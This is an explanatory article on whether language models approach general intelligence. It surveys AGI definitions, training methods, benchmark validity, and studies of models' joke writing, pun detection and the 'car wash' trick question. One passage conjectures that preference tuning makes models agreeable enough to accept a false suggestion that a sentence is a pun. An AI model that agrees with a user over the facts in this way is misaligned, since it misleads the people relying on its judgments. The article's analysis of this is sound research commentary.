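# How far language models are from artificial general intelligence, and what informal tests show about it

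## What is meant by general intelligence and by an informal test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one thing well, as a chess program does. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text, and people disagree widely about how close they are to AGI. Many users judge this with a small, informal test. They ask a model for a joke, give it a trick question or have it write a simple game, and they take the result as a sign that AGI is near or far. How strongly such a result supports either conclusion depends on how AGI is defined and on whether success at a small task indicates general ability.

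### Three kinds of definition

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence, which the early proponents treated as a later stage, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026 prompted by the dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The definitions in serious use fall into three kinds.

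One kind is economic. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". What counts is whether the system does the job better than people do, by whatever means. (The company's chief executive restated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity in April 2026, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives no definition of the term.)

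Another kind of definition compares the system with a person, ability by ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten equally weighted components, including mathematics, reading and writing, and long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues use a different list of ten faculties. For each one, they would place the system on the distribution of scores from a sample of adults, producing a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

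The last kind concerns learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. A *general* intelligence in the human sense would then learn efficiently across the whole range of tasks that people take on.

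The same system can qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Hendrycks and colleagues say theirs concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. They give reading and writing a tenth of the total score, so a well-written paragraph is evidence of AGI under their definition. It is nearly irrelevant for Chollet, who would leave both skills out of a test of general intelligence because people acquire them through practice and a developer can give a machine as much practice as it needs.

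### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. A program splits each prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a number, so the model receives a sequence of numbers rather than letters. A rare word may become three or four tokens, and a token's number doesn't show which letters the token contains. Burnell and colleagues describe this process as lossy, and they cite two symptoms of it, models' trouble with spelling and the errors that small changes in the text can cause.

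Developers usually begin training a language model by having it predict text. At each position in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (Formally, training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text.) Predicting well takes more than grammar, since the most likely next word in a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the pick is normally partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

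A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Preference tuning trains it to answer them. In a common version, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting assistant has a recognisable manner shaped by what raters like, which can include wrong or dull answers.

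Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a human rater to check a model's answers. The program may compare a number with the known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He observes that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out such steps before it answers. The method works for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, but not for writing jokes.

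### Benchmarks, contamination and jaggedness

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which researchers do not observe directly. The task is answering grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

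A fixed set of questions makes results comparable, but once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it would not have worked out, a problem known as contamination. Intelligence tests for people assume that the test-taker has not practised on them. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for language models, because their training data include many similar tests and the material that test designers drew on. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping questions private. A riddle that has been on the web for twenty years is public, and a user who types it in cannot check what the model has already seen.

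A score also means little without a human baseline, the score people get on the same test under the same conditions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. If a model may search the internet during a history quiz, the people in the baseline should be allowed to search too, but then, as Burnell and colleagues note, the quiz no longer measures memory. Informal testers mostly don't collect a baseline. Someone who posts a model's silly answer to a trick question seldom knows what share of people would have given the same answer.

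Language models do some things people find hard and fail at some things people find easy, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. The idea of a "jagged frontier" between what a model can and cannot do comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises it, 758 consultants worked with a language model, did much better on the tasks it could handle, and did worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. A task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to which side of the frontier it fell on. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same unevenness between single prompts, where users get a correct answer to one question and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The frontier also moves as models improve, so *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting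 every reported inability on each new model.

### The informal test and the inference behind it

An informal test is a prompt or task that a user makes up or borrows and judges by eye, without a fixed scoring procedure. Users also call this vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the users it surveyed had done it, and characterises it as testing in which users tailor both the questions and the criteria for a good answer to themselves.

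For picking a tool this is perfectly sensible. A programmer who tries a model on last week's bug learns something about how it will do on next week's, because the test is a sample of the work. Judging the distance to AGI calls for a longer inference, and testers seldom spell it out:

1. The model passed (or failed) task X.
2. In people, X goes with ability A.
3. So the model has (or lacks) A.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers in a few seconds is a decent sign of mathematical ability in a person, but not in a pocket calculator. Someone who can do this without paper has probably practised a lot, can hold several figures in mind at once, and will probably cope with fractions and word problems too. A calculator is faster than any such person, but it cannot tell which two numbers in a word problem need multiplying. Musser calls calculators "superhuman but narrow". The person's speed is a sign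 of more general abilities because the person needed them to do the multiplication. The calculator can multiply without those abilities because an engineer designed a circuit for that task.

Chollet makes the same argument about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn it, but a chess program need not have learned anything. He concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. Similarly, people with large vocabularies tend to score high on intelligence tests, but a language model's designer decides its vocabulary, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* calls it absurd to estimate the model's intelligence from it.

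Psychologists do not assume that step 2 holds, even for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that they validate a test on a sample of the population they plan to use it on. Those samples did not include language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that a model's score on a human test does not by itself justify saying that the model has the human trait.

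Step 2 may still be true for language models. The calculator proves only that it can fail for a machine, and a language model differs from a calculator in that nobody wired in its skills one at a time. Predicting the next word requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, thinks language is special because a system that masters it also gains a broad and open-ended capacity. The connection between language and other abilities might even be tighter in these models than in people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. By contrast, *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the abilities that produce human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and that human intuitions about how an AI system will generalise from one task to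 the next are therefore badly wrong. Both positions are claims about which abilities go together in these systems, and deciding between them requires data on many tasks.

### Two errors, and the question of validity

Someone who relies on step 2 where it does not hold can credit the model with an ability it lacks or deny it one it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "anthropomorphism" to mean reading human-like qualities into a model too easily. For the opposite mistake, it borrows the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial", which covers both dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a human way and holding models to standards that people would not meet.

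A calculator can also illustrate how a test can lead us to wrongly deny an ability. If a person doesn't answer "what is two plus two?", you might suspect that he cannot add. You cannot type that question into a calculator, because it has no letter keys, yet it adds flawlessly. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), call causes of failure other than a lack of the tested ability auxiliary factors, and compare them to the nerves of a student who knows the material but fails the exam. For a language model, the obstacle may be the wording of the prompt, the way the text splits into tokens, or the format of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives an example from false-belief tests, which check whether the test-taker understands that another person can believe something untrue. A model trained only to predict the next token may be unable to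 reply in the required format, but still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one.

Even step 1 is less reliable than it looks, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating the same task can give "wildly different results", particularly when the task has many steps. A single good or bad answer may therefore not be typical of the model.

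Whether step 2 holds depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Ability A is a construct, which means that nobody can measure it directly, as one can measure height. Bean and colleagues write that if a benchmark for "intelligence" has construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, and that if it doesn't, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

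We can partly check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two criteria that go back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a riddle measures reasoning, for example, models that solve it should also tend to do well on other reasoning tests, and success on the riddle should correlate more strongly with scores on those tests than with scores on spelling tests. These correlations have to be measured across models, because a correlation among schoolchildren doesn't establish what the riddle measures in models.

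Even professional test-makers are lax about this. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A user with one prompt and one answer normally has neither, so the case for step 2 has to come from studies in which researchers gave many models the same kind of task many times.

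## Asking a model for a joke

A request for a joke can test three abilities: writing a joke, explaining why one works, and predicting what an audience will find funny. People can have one without the others. Many readers laugh at cartoons they couldn't have captioned, and professional comedians try out new material on small crowds because they can't predict which lines will get a laugh. If a user doesn't laugh at a chatbot's joke, that doesn't show which of the three abilities was missing.

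Humour has long been proposed as a test of machine intelligence. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) cites earlier work that calls humour "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to manage it. The argument is that a joke may depend on any piece of knowledge, and on what the listener expects and is willing to laugh at, so no narrow method could cover it. Psychological studies cited in *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) suggest that humour and intelligence go together in people, but this doesn't establish that they do in language models.

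### The same 25 jokes

A few months after ChatGPT's public release, Jentzsch and Kersting asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten differently worded requests and a new conversation each time. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes it produced were versions of the same 25. The most frequent, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", and the top four made up about half of the total. All 25 are old jokes that an ordinary web search finds in the same wording.

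The scarecrow joke is a decent pun, and a user who asks for only one joke can't tell whether the model composed it or recited it. When ChatGPT altered known jokes, they often stopped making sense. In one stock joke a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another he puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT twice mixed the two and had him put his money in the blender to make time fly. It could explain real jokes accurately, but it also invented explanations for jokes that had no punchline.

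Models have improved a good deal since then. By 2026 they were writing jokes about whatever news headline they were given, which is hard to do by reciting memorized jokes, and the better ones could explain most *New Yorker* cartoons. But their jokes are still repetitive. When Cocchieri and colleagues asked nine models from 2024 and early 2025 for puns of a set form, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini produced a valid pun every time, but only 38% of its subjects were distinct, compared with 82% for people given the same task.

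### Real puns and spoiled ones

A pun needs a word that makes sense in two ways in its sentence. "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" works because "interest" can mean both what bankers earn and what tired old people lose. If "ukulele" replaces "interest", both meanings are gone and only the rhythm of a joke is left.

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) used swaps like this to test whether models understand puns or only recognise their form. Their opening example takes a pun on the word "attention" and replaces that word with "ukulele". A person can see that the new word has no second meaning to play on. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, still labelled the result a pun, and its explanation relied on two words that don't sound enough alike to make one.

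The full test used 200 puns, each spoiled in four ways. The spoiled versions of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (drag on) end in "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" and "tick". GPT-4o did best of the seven models. It correctly rejected 59% of the sentences in which a synonym of the hidden phrase, such as "prolong", replaced the pun word, but only 33% of those with a nonsensical soundalike, such as "brag gone". All seven models were right more than 80% of the time on randomly generated sentences, so they were not calling everything a pun.

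The best-known figure from this research is lower still. Cardiff University's press release about the study, *Why the long interface?* (2025), quotes a researcher as saying that success on unfamiliar puns can fall "as low as 20%", against the 50% expected from guessing. That comparison needs some care because the spoiled sets contain no puns at all. A model that labels every pun-like sentence a pun will score far below 50%, while one that always answers "no" will score 100%. The low figure reflects a strong tendency to answer "yes". Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain it either. Zangari and Marcuzzo gathered another 128 puns, some from websites and some of their own invention, and mixed them with an equal number of non-puns. With the best prompt for each, the models scored between 75% and 87% on a measure that counts both missed puns and false alarms.

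The models seem to mistake ordinary sentences for puns when the wording resembles that of familiar puns. In an older collection that many studies had relied on, 171 of the 173 test sentences that contained one of six stock patterns, such as "Old ... never die, they just ...", were puns, so a model could do well on them by spotting the pattern. Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore built a set in which half of the sentences with such patterns were not puns, for example "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified 98% of the puns in this set, but about 30% of the sentences it labeled as puns were ordinary ones.

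Cocchieri and colleagues found the same weakness and compared the models with 60 fluent English speakers who did the same tasks. Their benchmark, Phunny, consists of 350 puns in which the answer starts with the subject of the question. For example, the answer to a question about a dog that is incontrovertibly true is "dogma". They wrote the puns, searched the web for each and threw out 20 that already existed. They made false puns by changing the subject but not the answer.

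| | Understands a real pun | Rejects a false pun | Completes a pun | Distinct subjects when writing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 4.7% | 93.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 16.2% | 79.9% | 60.0% |
| Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) | 14.9% | 47.7% | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| People | 87.9% | 90.9% | 85.7% | 82.3% |

o3-mini beat people at completing puns and almost never noticed when a pun was missing. Asked about a van that draws maps, with the answer "cartographer", it accepted the pun on the grounds that a map-drawing van plays on the word's usual meaning. The wordplay had depended on "car", which was gone. It also turned down a real pun, a car that fixes things and is therefore a carpenter, because carpenters work with wood. A tester who had only watched o3-mini complete puns would reasonably have assumed that it knew what made them puns. That assumption would have been safe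 for the people in the study, who did well at both tasks. Saying "no" isn't a sign of understanding either, since the tiny Phi-3.5 rejected more false puns than any other model and also failed on 85% of the real ones.

### Explaining a joke that works

Models do much better when the joke is sound and they only have to explain it. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) reports that some models explain puns as well as people do, or better. Cartoons are harder because the reader often has to infer something that no single word reveals. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, built a benchmark, HumorBench, from about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest and the site Cartoonstock. The model reads the caption and a description of the drawing, then explains the joke. In one cartoon, a shark with a person standing on its back says to another shark,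 "How about some help carrying the groceries?" A correct explanation has to include the fact that, to the sharks, the person is the groceries. The researchers listed one to three such facts per cartoon, and GPT-4o checked each explanation for them.

OpenAI's o3, the best model in the test, supplied 87.5% of the required facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 supplied about 80%. These scores are probably a little high, because GPT-4o passed 15% of the explanations that human experts had failed. On the 100 facts that models missed most often, o3 scored 59.85%, partly because the facts were chosen based on the models' own failures. Only 40% of the models found the shark fact, which is in this set. Narad and colleagues say that several of these cartoons are easy for people, but they don't give a human pass rate.

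The most surprising result was that training on technical problems made models better at explaining cartoons. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its general model V3, using only science and mathematics problems. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus got its reasoning training from mathematics and code. Both explained cartoons better than the models they started from, and R1-Zero came close to DeepSeek-R1, whose training had also included material such as reading comprehension. On the hard set, R1-Zero and R1 tied at 51%, against 40% for V3. The models had already learned about things like sharks and shopping by predicting ordinary text. The technical training seems to have made them better at using that knowledge, perhaps because explaining a cartoon also means forming a guess, checking it against the details and dropping it if it doesn't fit.

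Scores on HumorBench also rise with scores on other reasoning tests. The rank correlation was 0.74 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 0.94 with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, once the researchers left out the o-series models, which OpenAI had trained for those puzzles. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because its reported significance level fits a comparison of only six models.

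In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) got a less favourable result for reasoning models. They had eight models from 2024 and early 2025 explain 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types: puns on a word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, popular Reddit jokes that need only common sense, and Reddit jokes about people or events in the news. One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations, and two outside raters checked a sample. Puns on double meanings were the easiest for the models and topical jokes the hardest. One topical joke refers to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. In a comparison of six models, the larger ones all recognised the reference, while GPT-4o Mini explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters.

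The two reasoning models in this study, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, did no better than ordinary models, and the smaller one came last. Loakman and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics and code was the cause, which is nearly the opposite of what Narad and colleagues concluded. The two findings may be compatible. The small versions are Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output, which may not help a small model as much as learning to reason by trial and error. The scoring also differed, because HumorBench's grader checks for the required fact and ignores anything extra, while Loakman and colleagues took marks off for errors. A model that gives six interpretations, one of them right, can pass the first test and fail the second. R1-Zero's result is better evidence of what mathematical training does, because it compares a model before and after that training,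 with nothing else added.

### Writing jokes and choosing the funny one

None of this tests whether a model can make anyone laugh. SemEval, a recurring competition for language-processing systems, held its first task on writing jokes in 2026. Entrants wrote jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese that were about a given news headline or included given words, and people voted on the jokes in pairs. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the system that came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. The system had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 list associations with the topic and develop them into 50 candidate jokes. A separate program, trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes, then picked one.

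Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that picking is now the hard part, because a model can produce plenty of plausible jokes but is bad at telling which ones people will like. They asked a language model which of two jokes was better and compared its answers with human votes in three collections. It agreed with people 41%, 32% and 37% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A picker they trained agreed with them 83%, 64% and 77% of the time. However, a picker trained on Reddit votes dropped to 52% and 51% on the other two collections, so it had mostly learned Reddit users' taste. The competition result fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because nobody entered random picks from the same candidates for comparison. It also compares the systems only with each other, not with a human writer.

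In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) studied only how models choose jokes. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence on a black card with the funniest white card they can find. The researchers took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a player chooses among ten white cards, and gave each round twice, in a different order, to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. The models picked the same card as the player 13–18% of the time. Picking at random would match the player 10% of the time, and always picking the card that is most popular overall, without reading the black card, would match 19% of the time.

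Five of the leading models of their time did worse than a popularity table, which is a poor result but doesn't show that they lack a sense of humour. No two players in the records judged the same ten cards, so nobody knows how often people would agree. If one player could guess another's pick only 20% of the time, a score of 18% would be respectable. The prompt also asked for the funniest card rather than the one a typical player would pick, so the study measured shared taste more than the ability to predict an audience. The study does show that the models' taste differs from people's in a consistent way. Any two models agreed on 21–45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Part of this had nothing to do with humour, since DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the third card in the list and Grok 4 favoured the last.

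These five include the newest models in any of the studies here. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show how good its sense of humour is. The findings on spoiled puns concern older models, from 2024 and early 2025. Scores on other tests have risen so fast that someone should repeat the pun tests before anyone cites the findings as a limit of language models.

### Two proposed causes of weak jokes

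One suggested cause of models' trouble with puns is that they receive text as numbered tokens instead of letters. A model has no direct information about how a word sounds, so it must infer from written text that "dragon" sounds like "drag on". Consistent with this explanation, Loakman and colleagues found that models made more errors on puns that rely on sound than on puns that rely on double meanings. Zangari and Marcuzzo had five native speakers review 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on spoiled puns, and in 50 of them the model had paired words that don't sound or look enough alike.

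Tokens can't be the whole explanation. In 66 of the same 80 answers, the sentence gave no support for the meaning GPT-4o had read into it, and noticing that doesn't require information about how words sound. On HumorBench, wordplay made up a smaller share of the hard set (19%) than of the whole (24%). "Brag gone" fooled the models more than "tick" did, which suggests that they detect its similarity to "drag on". Zangari and Marcuzzo think the models may be repairing the sentence, in effect answering a question about a pun they have memorized instead of the sentence they were given.

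Preference tuning may be the other cause. Raters tend to reward agreeable answers, and a model that has learned to agree may go along with the suggestion that a sentence is a pun. Raters and safety rules also discourage offence. Zangari and Marcuzzo cite studies that attribute to this a "washed-out" humour without the surprise that many jokes need. Preference tuning would also explain the scarecrow joke, because an old pun is recognisably a joke and upsets nobody. The loss of variety extends to other open-ended writing. This explanation is a conjecture, because Zangari and Marcuzzo did not run the obvious test of comparing models before and after preference tuning.

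The card game gives mixed support to the idea that preference tuning has made these models timid. The models chose cards about politics and society 6–8% of the time and cards about identity 3–5% of the time, compared with 14% and 10% for the players, which looks like caution. But all the models except GPT-5.2 chose more sexual jokes than the players did, and all five chose more jokes about bodily functions, so any timidity does not extend to vulgarity.

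### Does a joke need general intelligence?

If humour were AI-complete, a small model trained mainly to be funny should not do well. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) claim in *HumorRank* that such models can match far larger ones. They had nine models write jokes for 300 news headlines from SemEval and 400 other prompts, then ran a tournament in which two language models judged pairs of jokes. One of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B, was also a contestant. The nine included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and HumorGen-7B, a humour model that Ajayi and Mitra had built with 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

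"Parity" overstates the results in *HumorGen* (2026), the paper that describes the small model. The model came fourth in a tournament of 15 models on 50 headlines, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times its size, but well behind GPT-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was rated 238 points below GPT-5, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that the judge would prefer GPT-5's joke about four times in five.

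HumorRank's two judge models produced nearly the same ranking, but this is weak evidence that a human audience would agree with it, because Fettach and colleagues found that models have similar preferences, which differ from people's. Ajayi and Mitra do report that on difficult pairs, people agreed with the judges about as much as with each other. The small model also benefited from distillation, which means its makers trained it on the output of larger models.

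Even so, the result counts against the simple version of the claim. No one would call a 7-billion-parameter model AGI, yet a judge preferred HumorGen-7B's headline jokes to those of a much larger general model. Specialised training can evidently produce some skill at short jokes without a matching rise in other abilities, much as a chess program can be good only at chess. The comparison is imperfect because HumorGen-7B was already a general language model, trained on a wide range of text, before it was trained on comedy. Explaining cartoons seems more closely tied to general ability, since it improved with mathematical training and rose with scores on science questions. So although users mostly ask for jokes, a good explanation of an unfamiliar joke is better evidence of general reasoning than a good joke is.

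### What a fair joke test would need

A fair test would first check that the joke is new. Asking for a joke in ten fresh conversations shows whether the model reuses a few jokes, and a web search catches most stock ones. It also helps to require something that no old joke could contain, such as this morning's headline or two unrelated words, as SemEval did. If the aim is to test understanding, some of the jokes should be altered so that they are no longer funny, because a model that labels every sentence funny would otherwise get full marks.

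The raters should be people who see the jokes in shuffled order and don't know which ones came from a machine. Someone who knows a chatbot wrote a joke may laugh less, or may be impressed that it managed one at all. There should be a good number of raters, drawn from the audience the test is about, because Reddit's votes predicted other people's so badly.

Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that researchers often compare a model's raw output with jokes that comedians or online voters have already selected. For a fair comparison, people should get the same headline, time and number of attempts as the model, and either both sides or neither should get to discard their failures. Which people to ask depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues want a system to match a well-educated adult, so for them the right comparison is with ordinary people, most of whom are not very funny on demand.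 OpenAI's Charter asks for a system that outperforms humans at economically valuable work, so its comparison is with people who write jokes professionally. A model could easily beat the first group and lose to the second, so a test that included only one group would address only one of the definitions.

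## The car wash question

A trick question is easier to mark than a joke because it has a right answer and the tester needs no audience. In the best-known one of 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking.

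*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the Mastodon post to 15 February, but the question is slightly older. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi*, an Italian news article, reproduces a 13 February post whose writer had tried the question on four chatbots and said he hadn't come up with it himself. The Mastodon post later drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

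IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two reactions to the answer. Some people took it as proof that AI isn't intelligent, and one wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." Others blamed the question for leaving too much out, and screenshots of single answers couldn't show which group was right.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

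Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, repeated the question more systematically. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) describes how each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 gave both answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 said "drive" seven times out of ten.

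The ranking doesn't closely follow general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer and more expensive but was right only four times. Models that chose "walk" typically wrote that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some right answers came with worse reasons than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

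This was a vendor's own test, and Wunderlich's article recommends "context engineering", for which Opper sells tools. Opper did publish every run, so others can check the count. But ten runs per model is a small sample, since a model that is right 80% of the time will still score ten out of ten about once in nine attempts. Opper also used each model's default settings, and some models write out more reasoning when a user asks for it. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail are typically small ones or have this "thinking" switched off. That explains only some of the results. A Hacker News user got "drive" from Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0 out of 10 in Opper's test, by setting reasoning to medium, but got "walk" from GPT-5.2 even with reasoning set to high.

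Opper also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% said "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5. Seven models did better than the people and 45 did worse.

According to a comment on Hacker News, people take Rapidata's surveys in mobile apps instead of watching an advertisement, and they get no reward for a correct answer. Some of the 10,000 no doubt tapped a button without reading. But if every attentive person said "drive", 57% of the participants would have had to tap at random to produce this result, so quite a few probably read the question and still got it wrong. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. We attribute this to inattention rather than a lack of general intelligence.

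### Distance against the purpose of the trip

A written answer shows only which option won. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven models preferred one option to the other, using models that anyone can download and whose probabilities researchers can therefore read directly. They put the car wash 100 metres away, phrased the question in six ways, and started the model's answer for it with the word "Final:". They then compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is the log-odds of walking:

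score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive score means "walk" is more likely. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged +2.2. That makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive" (e^2.2 ≈ 9), or 90% likely if we count only these two answers. For six of the seven models, "walk" was more likely in all six phrasings, with average scores of up to +13.8, or about a million to one.

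The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer for the car wash is always "drive", because the car has to be there. A model that based its answer on this requirement would score below zero at every distance, and its curve would be flat. For comparison, they asked the same models about going for coffee, where it makes sense to walk short distances and drive long ones.

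In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for coffee, and the car wash curve ran below the coffee curve by a roughly constant amount. This shift is the effect of the hidden requirement to bring the car. For Qwen3.5-27B it averaged −2.4, which divides the odds of "walk" by 11. But the odds of "walk" for a coffee shop 10 metres away were about 450 to 1, so the model still preferred "walk" for short trips to the car wash. The last two columns of the table give the shortest distance tested at which each model preferred to drive.

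| Model | Average score, car wash at 100 m | Probability of "walk" | Average shift from the requirement | Drives to the car wash from | Drives for coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | over 99.9% | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 99% | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | over 99.9% | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 99.7% | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 90% | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
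| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 91% | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 8% | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

"Roughly constant" slightly overstates how steady the gap is, because it was 3.7 for Qwen3.5-27B at 10 metres. Any two curves that fall with distance will also look somewhat alike. The fact that the car wash curves fall at all is stronger evidence, since the car has to be at the car wash whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres.

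GPT-OSS-120B is the exception, with an output of "drive" in all six phrasings. Its car wash curve also falls with distance, but its preference for walking is weak to begin with (71% for coffee 10 metres away), so a shift of ordinary size is enough to change its answer to "drive". Its success also depends on the procedure. When Opper had the model write a reason with its answer, the answer was "walk" nine times out of ten.

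These scores measure which answer a model favours before it has written any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, which would take about twenty hours. A reasoning model might correct such a mistake before answering, but Li and colleagues found a similar effect in written answers. On 19 everyday scenarios with a hidden requirement, 14 models averaged 70.0% correct when the misleading detail was strong and 84.3% when it was weak.

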